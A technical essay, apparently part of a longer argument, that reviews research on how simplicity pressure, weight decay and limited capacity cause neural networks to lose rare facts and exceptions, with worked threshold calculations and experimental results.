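*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested models with public training data on trivia questions and counted the training documents that supported each answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when around ten documents supported the answer, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did.

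The document counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 counted documents by hand and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained some of it. So a count of ten may include only three or four documents with enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents that supported selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many supporting documents but barely changed on those with few, because a model of that size had hardly learned those facts even with the documents. The experiment shows that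 documents cause recall, but it gives little information about what a model loses when a fact is rare.

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of BLOOM's parameter count. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take at least a quadrillion parameters, though the paper says a quintillion in another place. Both figures are extrapolated from one family of 2022 models that saw their training data about once, so they are poor forecasts for today's models. Giving a model the right paragraph to read worked much better, especially on the rarest facts, and a penalty on weights can't remove facts supplied this way.

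*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later research and finds that the problem persists in specialist fields. In one medical test, open-source models missed about 60 percent of the rare diseases in a set of patient records, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. The loss is part of the reason. If a text says that someone was born in eighteenth-century France, a model can often predict the next words better on average by guessing that the person was a peasant than by trying to recall who it was. The review also cites Barron and White, who found that models with limited capacity learn rules before facts, while larger ones store more facts and extrapolate less by rule. Simplicity pressure meant to favour general solutions should therefore make a large model somewhat more like a small one, with fewer stored facts and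 more reliance on rules.

### Storage per parameter

Capacity, how much a model of a given size can store, limits all three kinds of memorization. Morris and colleagues measured it by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on data with no rules to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704. They calculated how many bits a model had stored by subtracting its total cross-entropy loss on the data, in bits, from the total information in the data.

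As the number of training sequences grew, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. This is a lower limit, since longer or better training might fit in more. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter on average. So although weight decay barely penalizes the later digits of a weight, ordinary training stores very little in them.

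Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data test on another set of small transformers and obtains about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the usual range at 2 to 4, and the lower end comes from experiments on made-up facts. It also cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Capacity evidently depends on the network's design and training, but every estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

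Even the highest capacity estimates let a model store very little per training token. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 520 tokens. Large models can therefore store only part of their training data, even if nobody adds a simplicity penalty.

Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could hold and found that it had memorized passages with rare words most strongly. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized passages contained text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, that had been included by accident. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Their score measures what the model has stored beyond what general knowledge of text would predict, so unusual passages can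 score higher than ordinary ones. The result still shows that rarity alone does not keep a model from storing a case. General rules predict a Japanese sentence in an English collection very badly, so storing it saves many bits even though it occurs only once.

### What happens when the least-shared weights go

The most direct evidence on the different kinds of memorization comes from editing a trained model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated the parts of the weights that many inputs use from those that few inputs use, then deleted the parts that few inputs use.

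They did this by measuring curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. Where curvature is high, a small move away from the trained weights raises the loss a lot. Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change in the relevant weights is enough to disrupt the memorization. Merullo and colleagues found the reverse when they averaged over many examples. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account from the company that did the work, explains that each memorized example depends on its own direction in the weights. Moving in that direction changes the loss on hardly anything else, so it looks almost flat on average. A mechanism that many inputs share keeps its curvature in the average.

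Calculating the curvature for every pair of weights in a large model is impossible, so the researchers used an approximation. For a matrix of weights $W$, it needs only the signals $a$ that enter the matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output:

$$F_W\approx \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

Each of the two averages has a set of characteristic directions, each with a strength. Pairing an output direction with an input direction gives one component of $W$, whose curvature is the product of the two strengths. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together accounted for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They edited two of the three weight matrices in the feed-forward part of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They computed the averages from about 20 million tokens of ordinary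 training text, and used a set of known memorized passages only to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

The edit connects to simplicity pressure through a textbook calculation. Near a trained solution, the loss along one direction looks like a parabola with curvature $h$. Adding the squared penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ moves the best value of that weight from $\theta^*$ to

$$\theta=\frac{h}{h+2\lambda}\,\theta^*$$

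The penalty therefore barely changes the weights along high-curvature directions and shrinks those along flat directions nearly to zero. Deleting the flattest components has a similar but cruder effect. It only approximates training with the penalty, because AdamW doesn't apply the penalty this way and because a model under pressure throughout training could find another way to do a task, while an edited model cannot.

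| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| The same trivia with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

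The edit almost eliminated recitation, even of quotations that were not used to set it up. The model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original accuracy on tests of logical reasoning, 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source, 74 to 86 percent on facts from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. It also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

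The edit damaged arithmetic more than the reasoning around it. In one problem, the edited model worked out correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, just as the original had, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23 to 16 percent, while accuracy on computer science questions from the same benchmark stayed at 26 percent. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorized sums or calculates them with precise machinery that few other inputs use. Flatness identifies weights that few inputs need, and some of those weights may hold a real method for calculating.

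Among the facts, accuracy fell most on the rarest. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive, one of the least frequent types of fact in the test, fell 78 percent from its original value, while accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Step 2 of the argument predicts this pattern, though the frequency ranking is approximate. It came from an earlier model in the family with different training data, and it partly reflects how neatly that model had encoded each type of fact.

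The same edit improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10 percent of the images, which the model could match only by memorizing them. The edit cut its accuracy on those false labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The model gave the true label for 66.5 percent of those images, up from 10.5, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. An otherwise similar model trained without random labels reached 77.2 percent. Removing memorization therefore helped when much of it was noise but hurt when the model had memorized facts about the world.

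They also trained versions of the image model with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6. Under stronger decay, memorized and ordinary images generally differed more in which parts of the curvature ranking they used, with a jump at around 0.3. The comparison doesn't measure how many images the model memorized, so stronger decay may have made memories easier to delete without deleting them.

The language tests contained no harmful requests, so they don't show whether a model's ability to refuse an unusual one would survive the deletion of memories, as logic did, or weaken, as recall of chief executives' names did. Merullo and colleagues also warn that deleted memories may return after further training.

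### Typical samples first

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found that image and text diffusion models, which generate data by starting from noise and removing it step by step, memorize typical samples before rare ones. This seems at first to contradict the findings above, since Feldman and Zhang's work on classifiers might suggest that rare samples are memorized first.

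Most of the experiments used artificial strings. Rules expand one symbol into two, then each of those into two more, for four rounds. Every symbol has four possible expansions, and in one round the choice among them follows a Zipf-like pattern, so some are common and others rare. The models trained on 20,000 of about 6.4 billion valid strings. As training went on, they began to output exact copies of training strings. Copies of strings built from common pieces appeared first, even when no string occurred twice in the training set. Training sets with heavier tails took longer to memorize, especially if the rare choices came early in the expansion, where they affect more of the string.

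Before whole copies appeared, the models already favoured fragments from their training data. To measure this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues estimated the share of fragments that a model copies instead of generating fairly:

$$\lambda=\frac{N_c-N_g f}{N_g(1-f)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is that share, not the weight decay coefficient. $N_g$ is the number of valid fragments the model generated, $N_c$ is the number of those that occur in the training data, and $f$ is the fraction of all valid fragments that occur in the training data. If the training data contains 20 percent of all valid fragments and 36 percent of the model's valid fragments occur in it, $\lambda$ is 0.2. The estimate counts any preference for training fragments as copying, including a bias toward common patterns.

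The findings conflict mostly because the two studies define memorization differently. Feldman's score is near zero for a typical photograph, since the rest of the training set teaches the same thing. The diffusion study measures how soon a model outputs a copy, and a copy made of common parts is the easiest to assemble. Both findings are compatible with networks learning common patterns first and needing individual examples for the rest. Models stopped partway through training overproduced common fragments, which the researchers link to the blandness people complain about in AI-generated material. Stopping early also limits complexity, so a strong complexity penalty might have a similar effect.

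Studies still disagree about timing. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that several studies of language models found rare text over-represented among memorized passages, as Morris and colleagues did. They also acknowledge that one study found random-looking strings entering the memorization phase earlier than more regular ones. The diffusion study confirmed its main findings on images but did not test language models that predict the next token.

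## How rare a case must be before a penalty removes it

When Merullo and colleagues deleted the weights that few inputs used, their model lost its rarest facts first. Step 2 of the argument implies that a model trained under a penalty from the start should similarly learn a case only if it occurs often enough. This frequency threshold depends on the strength of the penalty, how much capacity the case takes to store, and how badly the model does without it.

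### The break-even point

Suppose a model has a general rule and could also store one exception, such as the plural "oxen". Storing it makes the model's description $C$ bits longer. Each time "oxen" comes up in training, the stored exception reduces the error by $s$ bits, because the model gives the right answer a higher probability. If the rule alone gives "oxen" a probability of 1 in 32 and the stored exception raises this to almost 1, $s$ is about 5.

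A developer can make the pressure stronger than plain description length by multiplying the model's bits by some number $\mu$, so that training minimizes

$$\mu|H| + |D:H|$$

Storing an exception that occurs $n$ times adds $\mu C$ to the first term and takes $ns$ off the second. The total falls only if

$$n > \frac{\mu C}{s}$$

With $C=40$ and $s=5$, the model should keep the exception if it occurs more than 8 times at a multiplier of 1, or more than 80 times at a multiplier of 10. An exception that occurs 50 times should therefore be kept at a multiplier of 1 but removed at a multiplier of 10.

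Whether a case survives the penalty depends as much on how many bits storing it saves per occurrence as on how often it occurs. If the rule predicts a case so badly that storing it saves 50 bits, one occurrence is enough at a multiplier of 1, so a model of English can store a single Japanese passage. At a multiplier of 10, the same passage would have to occur more than 8 times. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of one half, storing the case saves at most one bit per occurrence, so the case must occur more than 40 times even at a multiplier of 1. A penalty can therefore remove a fairly common case that the rule nearly covers before a rarer one that the rule predicts very badly.

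Training code usually averages the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, and this changes the meaning of the threshold. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\lambda$ a fixed price per bit. The condition becomes

$$\frac{n}{N} > \frac{\lambda C}{s}$$

The exception must now make up a minimum share of the data to survive. Suppose a training set of a million examples contains "oxen" 50 times and $\lambda$ is one millionth, giving a multiplier of 1. The threshold is 8 occurrences, so the exception survives. If the developer adds nine million examples without the word and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, the effective multiplier rises to 10 and the threshold to 80. The model should drop the exception, even though all 50 examples are still in the training set.

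This calculation assumes that storing a case adds a fixed amount to the penalty and that training finds the model with the smallest total of loss and penalty. Weight decay doesn't penalize the number of bits stored, so whether it also has a threshold is a separate question.

### Minority collapse

In a network, the squared penalty produces a sharp cutoff for rare cases because the layers multiply one another. For a single weight near a trained solution, the penalty only multiplies the weight by the factor $h/(h+2\lambda)$ given earlier, where $h$ is the curvature. The weight gets small but never reaches exactly zero, which on its own would suggest that rare cases fade gradually.

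In a network that sorts inputs into $V$ classes, all the layers but the last turn the input into a list of numbers called its features. The last layer has one weight vector per class and takes its dot product with the features to get that class's score, and the scores determine the probabilities. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) simplifies this by dropping the lower layers and letting each training example have any features, subject only to a limit on their size. The usual justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any features.

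Fang and colleagues solved this model numerically for datasets with large and small classes. As the ratio of large to small class size grew, the weight vectors of the small classes moved closer together, and at a finite ratio they became identical. They called this minority collapse. For any input, the collapsed model gives all the small classes equal probability, so it can't tell them apart. Their proof covers only the limit in which the ratio goes to infinity.

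They also found the collapse in ordinary image networks trained with weight decay. In one test they kept five or six training images for each small class and enlarged only the large classes. When the large classes were 1,000 times the size of the small ones, accuracy on new images from the small classes had fallen. As in the "oxen" example, adding common examples hurt the rare ones by making them a smaller share of the training data.

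### The exact threshold

The cutoff itself comes from Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*. They replaced the size limits with two penalties, one on the last layer's weights $W$ and one on the features $H$, and required the features to be non-negative, as they are in many networks:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{CE}(Wh_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2$$

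In the best solution to this problem, the model ignores class $k$ entirely if its number of training examples $n_k$ satisfies

$$n_k \le \lambda_W\lambda_H N^2\,\frac{V}{V-1}$$

A short calculation shows where the cutoff comes from. All $n$ examples of a class end up with the same features $h$, and the class has one weight vector $w$. The penalty on the class is therefore $\frac{\lambda_W}{2}|w|^2+\frac{n\lambda_H}{2}|h|^2$. What matters for the prediction is the score, the product $t=w\cdot h$. The model can reach a given score with large weights and small features or the other way round, and the cheapest combination costs

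$$t\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

Although the penalty on each factor is squared, the total penalty for a score is proportional to the score. Raising the score slightly from zero lowers the average loss by about $t\,n/N$, which is also proportional to $t$. If $n/N$ is smaller than $\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, even the smallest increase adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. Larger increases don't help, because each further increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the class's score stays at zero. Squaring the condition and rearranging gives $n<\lambda_W\lambda_H N^2$, and the exact treatment adds the factor $V/(V-1)$.

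Pinto and colleagues, who apply the result to next-word prediction, print that factor inverted, as $(V-1)/V$. The error makes little difference when there are many classes. With a million examples, 1,000 classes and both penalties at 0.00001, the correct formula gives a threshold of 100.1 examples and the inverted one gives 99.9. With two classes, the thresholds would differ by a factor of four.

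If both penalties double, the threshold quadruples to about 400. Multiplying both by ten raises it a hundredfold, whereas in the bit calculation, ten times the pressure raised the threshold tenfold.

The theorem also gives the scores of the classes that survive. For a class with $n$ examples and a threshold of $n^*$, the model puts a probability of about $\sqrt{n^*/n}$ on wrong labels. In the example with 1,000 classes, the right label gets the following probabilities.

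| Training examples of the class | Both penalties 0.00001 | Both penalties 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 94% |

A blind guess among 1,000 classes would give a probability of 0.1 percent. When the penalties double, the class with 100,000 examples loses 3 percentage points and the class with 400 loses everything. The penalties also hurt classes well above the threshold, so a developer shouldn't assume that cases above it are safe. Pinto and colleagues derive the same pattern for words, with the loss rising faster on rare words than on common ones as both penalties rise.

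In the simplified classifier, the penalties remove rare cases well before they stop the whole model from working, as step 2 requires. The threshold class size grows with the square of the penalties when they rise together, so a class with 100 examples disappears at a tenth of the penalties that would remove a class with 10,000. The model stops predicting anything only when the largest class falls below the threshold, which Dang and colleagues call complete collapse. Classes of equal size all disappear together. In the example above, a million examples spread evenly over 1,000 classes would collapse once both penalties passed about 0.00003.

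### How well real networks follow it

Dang and colleagues trained several image networks and found that their features and last-layer weights took roughly the shapes the theorem predicts. But these runs provide little evidence about the threshold. In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the smallest class had 1,000 examples, while the formula puts the threshold at about one example for two of the networks and about ten for the third.

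Hong and Ling (2023) ran a closer test in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*. They derived the threshold independently, allowing negative features, and got the same formula without the factor $V/(V-1)$. They then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on five CIFAR-10 classes with 500 images each and five with 100, for 3,000 images in all. As the theory predicts, the small classes collapsed when $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ reached $\sqrt{100}/3000$, or about 0.0033.

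In another series of experiments, Hong and Ling held the penalty at 0.005 and the small classes at 100 images each, and enlarged the five large classes step by step. The formula predicts that the small classes collapse when the large ones reach about 300 images each, and the results again matched.

The theory predicted complete collapse less accurately. With three large and seven small classes, it puts the collapse at a penalty of 0.0102, but the network collapsed completely between 0.0086 and 0.0094. It had lost the small classes at about 0.0045, as predicted, so there was still a roughly twofold range of penalties in which it kept only the large ones.

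To make the experiment match the theory, Hong and Ling penalized the last layer's features directly and switched off ordinary weight decay. They also began training with much weaker penalties so that the network wouldn't collapse at the start. The agreement is therefore good evidence for the mathematics but weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

### What the simplified classifier leaves out

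The theorem's largest omission is how hard it is to recognize an input. Because the model can choose features freely, it can group an unusual photograph of a cat with the other cats as easily as a typical one. A rare subpopulation inside a large class therefore incurs no extra penalty, and the theorem sets no threshold for it. An unusual harmful request is a case of this kind. The right response may be a refusal, which is common enough, and the hard part is recognizing that this request calls for one. The threshold applies directly to rare answers, but it applies to rare questions only if something similar happens in the lower layers.

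The dependence on $N^2$ also comes partly from the simplification. The loss is an average over examples, but the penalty on features is a sum over them, so doubling every class in a dataset quadruples the threshold while only doubling the counts. More data of the same kind would then make a model lose more classes. Under the formula, a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens would ignore every one of them even if both penalties were 0.00001. Ordinary weight decay instead acts on the weights of the lower layers, whose number doesn't grow with the data. If the penalty on features were also an average, the threshold would be a fixed share of the data, as in the bit calculation.

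Language models also break the theorem's assumption that there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes, and Dang and colleagues leave the case of fewer dimensions open. LLaMA 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, but even its largest version has only about 16,000 dimensions, so the tokens have to share directions. In text, the same passage can also be followed by different words. The simplified model's features are free, so it can give two identical passages different features depending on what follows, which no real network can do.

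Finally, the theorem describes the best possible solution on the training data. It doesn't show that training finds that solution, and it doesn't directly apply to new examples.

### When a rule is cheaper than a list

A network can often learn a rule that covers many cases at once, instead of storing each case or getting it wrong. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies which of these a penalty favours. Grokking is a delayed jump in ability, in which a network gets all its training examples right early on but fails on new ones until it has trained for much longer.

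Their explanation is that the network contains two competing circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. One memorizes the training examples and develops faster, while the other carries out a general rule. Both can fit the training data, but higher scores for the right answers still reduce the loss, while weight decay keeps the weights small. A circuit that produces high scores with small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficient, therefore gradually displaces a less efficient one.

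Whether a rule or memorization is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A rule already covers any new example that follows it, so its penalty stays the same as the dataset grows. A memorizing circuit has to grow with nearly every example, so its penalty rises. Memorizing therefore has the smaller penalty on very small datasets, and the rule does on large ones. The two penalties are about equal at a size in between, called the critical dataset size.

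The strength of weight decay shouldn't move this point. To see why, suppose a rule costs $G$ and memorizing costs $m$ for each of $D$ examples. With a penalty multiplier $\mu$, the rule is cheaper when

$$\mu G < \mu m D, \quad\text{that is,}\quad D > \frac{G}{m}$$

The multiplier appears on both sides and cancels. In the break-even calculation for a single exception, it multiplied only the storage term, because the alternative was to leave the case wrong, and the penalty doesn't apply to errors. Varma and colleagues measure storage by the size of the weights and don't assume that every example takes the same amount to memorize, but the reasoning is the same.

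They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which no rule can produce. For a given score, these networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the weights needed by networks that had learned the rule stayed the same size.

Varma and colleagues let networks learn the rule from the full set of sums, then continued training them on a small part of it. Below a certain dataset size, the networks went back to memorizing, and accuracy on the sums left out fell from near perfect to almost zero. They call this ungrokking. The remaining sums still fit the rule, but memorizing them now incurred a smaller weight decay penalty than keeping the rule. The drop came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, and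 the accuracy curves almost coincide. They found a similar effect on other tasks.

They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums, apparently because the two circuits were about equally efficient and both remained. The random starting weights considerably affected each circuit's efficiency, so the critical size varied between runs.

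Fang and colleagues point out that a network with minority collapse can't get all its training examples right, because it gives the same answer to several classes. An ungrokked network gets every training example right and fails only on new ones. The two results describe different strengths of pressure. Under mild pressure, the network fits every training example and the penalty only affects how it does so, while stronger pressure makes the total loss lower when some examples are left wrong.

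The bit calculation can combine them. Suppose 20 different items follow one hidden rule, and each item occurs 20 times, with 5 bits at stake each time. Storing an item costs 40 bits and learning the rule costs 400. The total cost of each choice is then:

| Multiplier | Store each item | Learn the rule | Leave all 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

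The rule beats the list at every multiplier because there are more than ten items. But at multipliers above 5, the penalty on the rule exceeds the loss from the errors it prevents, so the best model omits it. With only five items, the rule is never the best option. The best model stores the items separately at multipliers of 1 and 2 and gets them wrong at 10.

For the third step of the argument, this means a rule for unusual requests would protect a model only if the rule prevented enough error, across all the cases it covers, to outweigh its penalty. If training includes only a handful of unusual harmful requests, a penalty may favour storing those few over learning what they have in common. The model would then respond correctly to the requests it had trained on but fail on new ones, and stronger weight decay wouldn't fix this.

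Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so their account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a bias with a similar effect. Their arithmetic task had two distinct kinds of circuit, but they expect a large language model to contain many circuits that vary in efficiency and speed of learning, so the sharp switch at one dataset size may not carry over to language models.

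### Limited size has a similar effect

A model can lose rare cases without any penalty if it is too small. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed this with a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once. Each task needs a set of features, and the network has room for only a fixed number. The best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which for feature $j$ of task $k$ is

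$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,a_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task comes up and $a_{k,j}$ is how much of the task the feature accounts for.

Suppose task A makes up 95 percent of the data and task B 5 percent, and in both tasks the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying importance by frequency gives A's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and B's first feature a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all of them for A, even though the fourth has an importance of only 1/16. A network with room for five also learns B's most important feature. Rare tasks are therefore at a disadvantage, and so are complex tasks, which spread their importance over many features.

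In this model, a limit on size and a penalty per feature lead to the same network. If the penalty is 0.055 per feature, the best network keeps the four features of A whose benefit exceeds it, and a network with room for only four features keeps the same ones. Reducing the size therefore acts like raising the penalty. But a size limit has no fixed cutoff. Whether the network keeps a rare feature depends on the benefit of the other features, so adding a new common task can make it drop a rare feature.

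Huang and colleagues confirmed the ranking by training networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 tasks. Narrow networks learned only the common tasks, even when trained ten times longer, which suggests they weren't merely slow. They could have represented any one of the rare tasks on its own, but the mixture kept them from learning it.

### Learning and forgetting a rare task

The ranking describes the best network, but training has to reach it through a sequence of updates. Examples of a rare task move some weights towards it. In a small network, updates from the common tasks push those weights back in the following batches, because the network is still learning the common tasks and needs the capacity. By the time the rare task comes up again, little of what the network learned about it remains. A large network soon learns the common tasks well, so their updates become weak and what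 it has learned of the rare task stays in place. As in the ranking, the rare feature lasts only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature it would replace.

Huang and colleagues kept a rare task's overall frequency fixed and varied the spacing of its examples, withholding them for a time and then supplying all the missed ones in a single batch. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned the task each time but lost almost all of it before its examples next appeared. Wide networks kept enough to improve each time. Longer gaps hurt every network, especially the narrow ones. Whether a network learns a rare case therefore depends on how its examples are spaced as well as how many there are.

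They then trained language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the open OLMo training code and up to 210 billion tokens of text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text. One was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens from pairwise comparisons, and the other was modular addition with arbitrary tokens for the numbers. They held out half of the 10,000 possible pairs from training to test whether a model had learned the structure or only memorized examples. The tasks appeared at rates from about a thousand instances per batch down to one every ten batches, which is about 5,000 instances in a full run.

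The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones did. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough went on to answer the withheld pairs correctly. As in the linear network, the loss on the comparison task was higher when the same number of instances came in widely spaced groups.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much updates from ordinary text disturbed the weights used for the comparison task. They compared the direction of those updates with the direction that would improve the task, using a similarity score that is zero when the two are unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the score averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches, which they interpreted as accidental collisions. In the one-billion-parameter model, it was practically zero. Updates from ordinary text were overwriting the rare task in the small model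 but mostly left it intact in the large one.

This gives memorization another use besides the one in Feldman's theorem. A model that remembers a few instances until it sees more can find the rule they share, but if it forgets them, it has to start again each time. Pressure that makes a model forget individual cases may therefore also prevent it from learning rules it could only find by accumulating those cases.

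Huang and colleagues tested two artificial tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters, so the sizes at which rare tasks disappear won't transfer directly to the largest current models. Their experiments compare model sizes and task frequencies, and the comparison with a penalty is based on the linear network. At the typical settings mentioned earlier, weight decay removes only about 1.3 percent of a weight over 1,280 steps. The narrow networks lost nearly everything in a gap of that length, so competition from common tasks did far more damage than mild weight decay could. Weight decay would need to be around a hundred times stronger to remove most of a rare case in the same time.

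## What strong weight decay did to rare items in experiments

Hong and Ling's image network lost its small classes close to the predicted threshold, but only after they replaced ordinary weight decay with a penalty on features. Developers of large models use ordinary weight decay, usually through AdamW. When several groups increased this weight decay step by step, some found that performance on rare items fell first, while others found that performance improved on rare classes or across the whole model.

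### Rare words in film reviews

Pinto and colleagues trained two of Apple's OpenELM language models (270 million and 3 billion parameters) and two Qwen2 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion) on film reviews. One dataset had 25,000 reviews and a larger version had 75,000. Each run lasted 10,000 steps with 64 sequences per step, or about 26 passes through the smaller set. They varied the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 2 and ran each setting with five random seeds.

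They computed the loss on the training text in two ways. The ordinary average counts each token of the text once, so a common word like "the" dominates it. The token-balanced loss first averages over the occurrences of each token and then over the vocabulary:

$$L_{\mathrm{bal}}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i:\,y_i=v}\ell_i$$

Here $V$ is the number of token types, $n_v$ is how often type $v$ is the next token, and $\ell_i$ is the loss at position $i$. This average weights every token type equally, so "mullet" counts as much as "the".

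| Weight decay | Average loss | Token-balanced loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the average loss by a third and the token-balanced loss to two and a half times its value without decay. The loss on the most common tokens barely changed, so nearly all the damage was to rare ones. The models also learned rare tokens more slowly than common ones, and stronger decay widened that gap. Most developers watch only the average loss, so they would have seen little sign of these effects.

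The model mostly became less confident in the right tokens rather than losing them altogether. A token-balanced loss of 0.066 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 94 percent, and 0.163 means about 85 percent. If the model had stopped predicting a token altogether, its loss on that token would be around 10, the value for a blind guess among 32,005 tokens, so at an average of 0.163, at most 1 or 2 percent of token types could have been lost this way. If the penalties in the threshold formula for simplified classifiers were the same as AdamW's coefficient, the formula would have removed every token at this setting, so it can't be used to predict which tokens a real model will lose.

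Pinto and colleagues measured only the training data, which the models had almost memorized. The models' accuracy was nearly 99 percent, and no model can predict new English text that well. The result therefore concerns how well a model remembers reviews it has seen many times, and any effective penalty should raise the loss on such text. A model that gives "mullet" a lower probability in a memorized review might predict it just as well or better in a new one. The rare items were also rare words, not rare facts or unusual requests, and an unusual request can consist entirely of common words.

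The coefficient alone is a poor guide to how strong the decay was in these runs. A coefficient of 1 is ten times the usual value, but the runs were short and the learning rate was low, starting at 0.00005 and falling toward zero. A weight with no support from the data would have lost only about a fifth of its size over the whole run. The much longer run described in the first section would remove nearly two thirds at the usual coefficient. Longer training at a coefficient of 1 could therefore do more harm than the table shows. At 0.1, the token-balanced loss rose by only 6 percent.

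### Wrong sums planted among right ones

Testing step 2 more cleanly requires a task where exceptions are easy to tell from the rule. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used modular addition, as Varma and colleagues did, but with remainders after dividing by 97, which gives 9,409 possible sums. They trained a small two-layer network on half of the sums, after replacing 35 percent of the training answers, about 1,650, with random ones. To get every training example right, the network had to learn the rule for most sums and memorize the random answers as exceptions. They scored it separately on the other half of the sums, all of which had correct answers.

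| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new sums | What the network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Rule and exceptions |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Rule and some exceptions |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Rule only |
| 20 | Chance level | Chance level | Neither |

With a weight decay of 15, the network gave the correct answer to the sums whose training answers were wrong, even though it had been trained on those wrong answers at every one of 2,000 steps. It first fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and learned the rule. Later it stopped giving the wrong answers, and its training accuracy fell abruptly from nearly 100 percent to about 65 percent.

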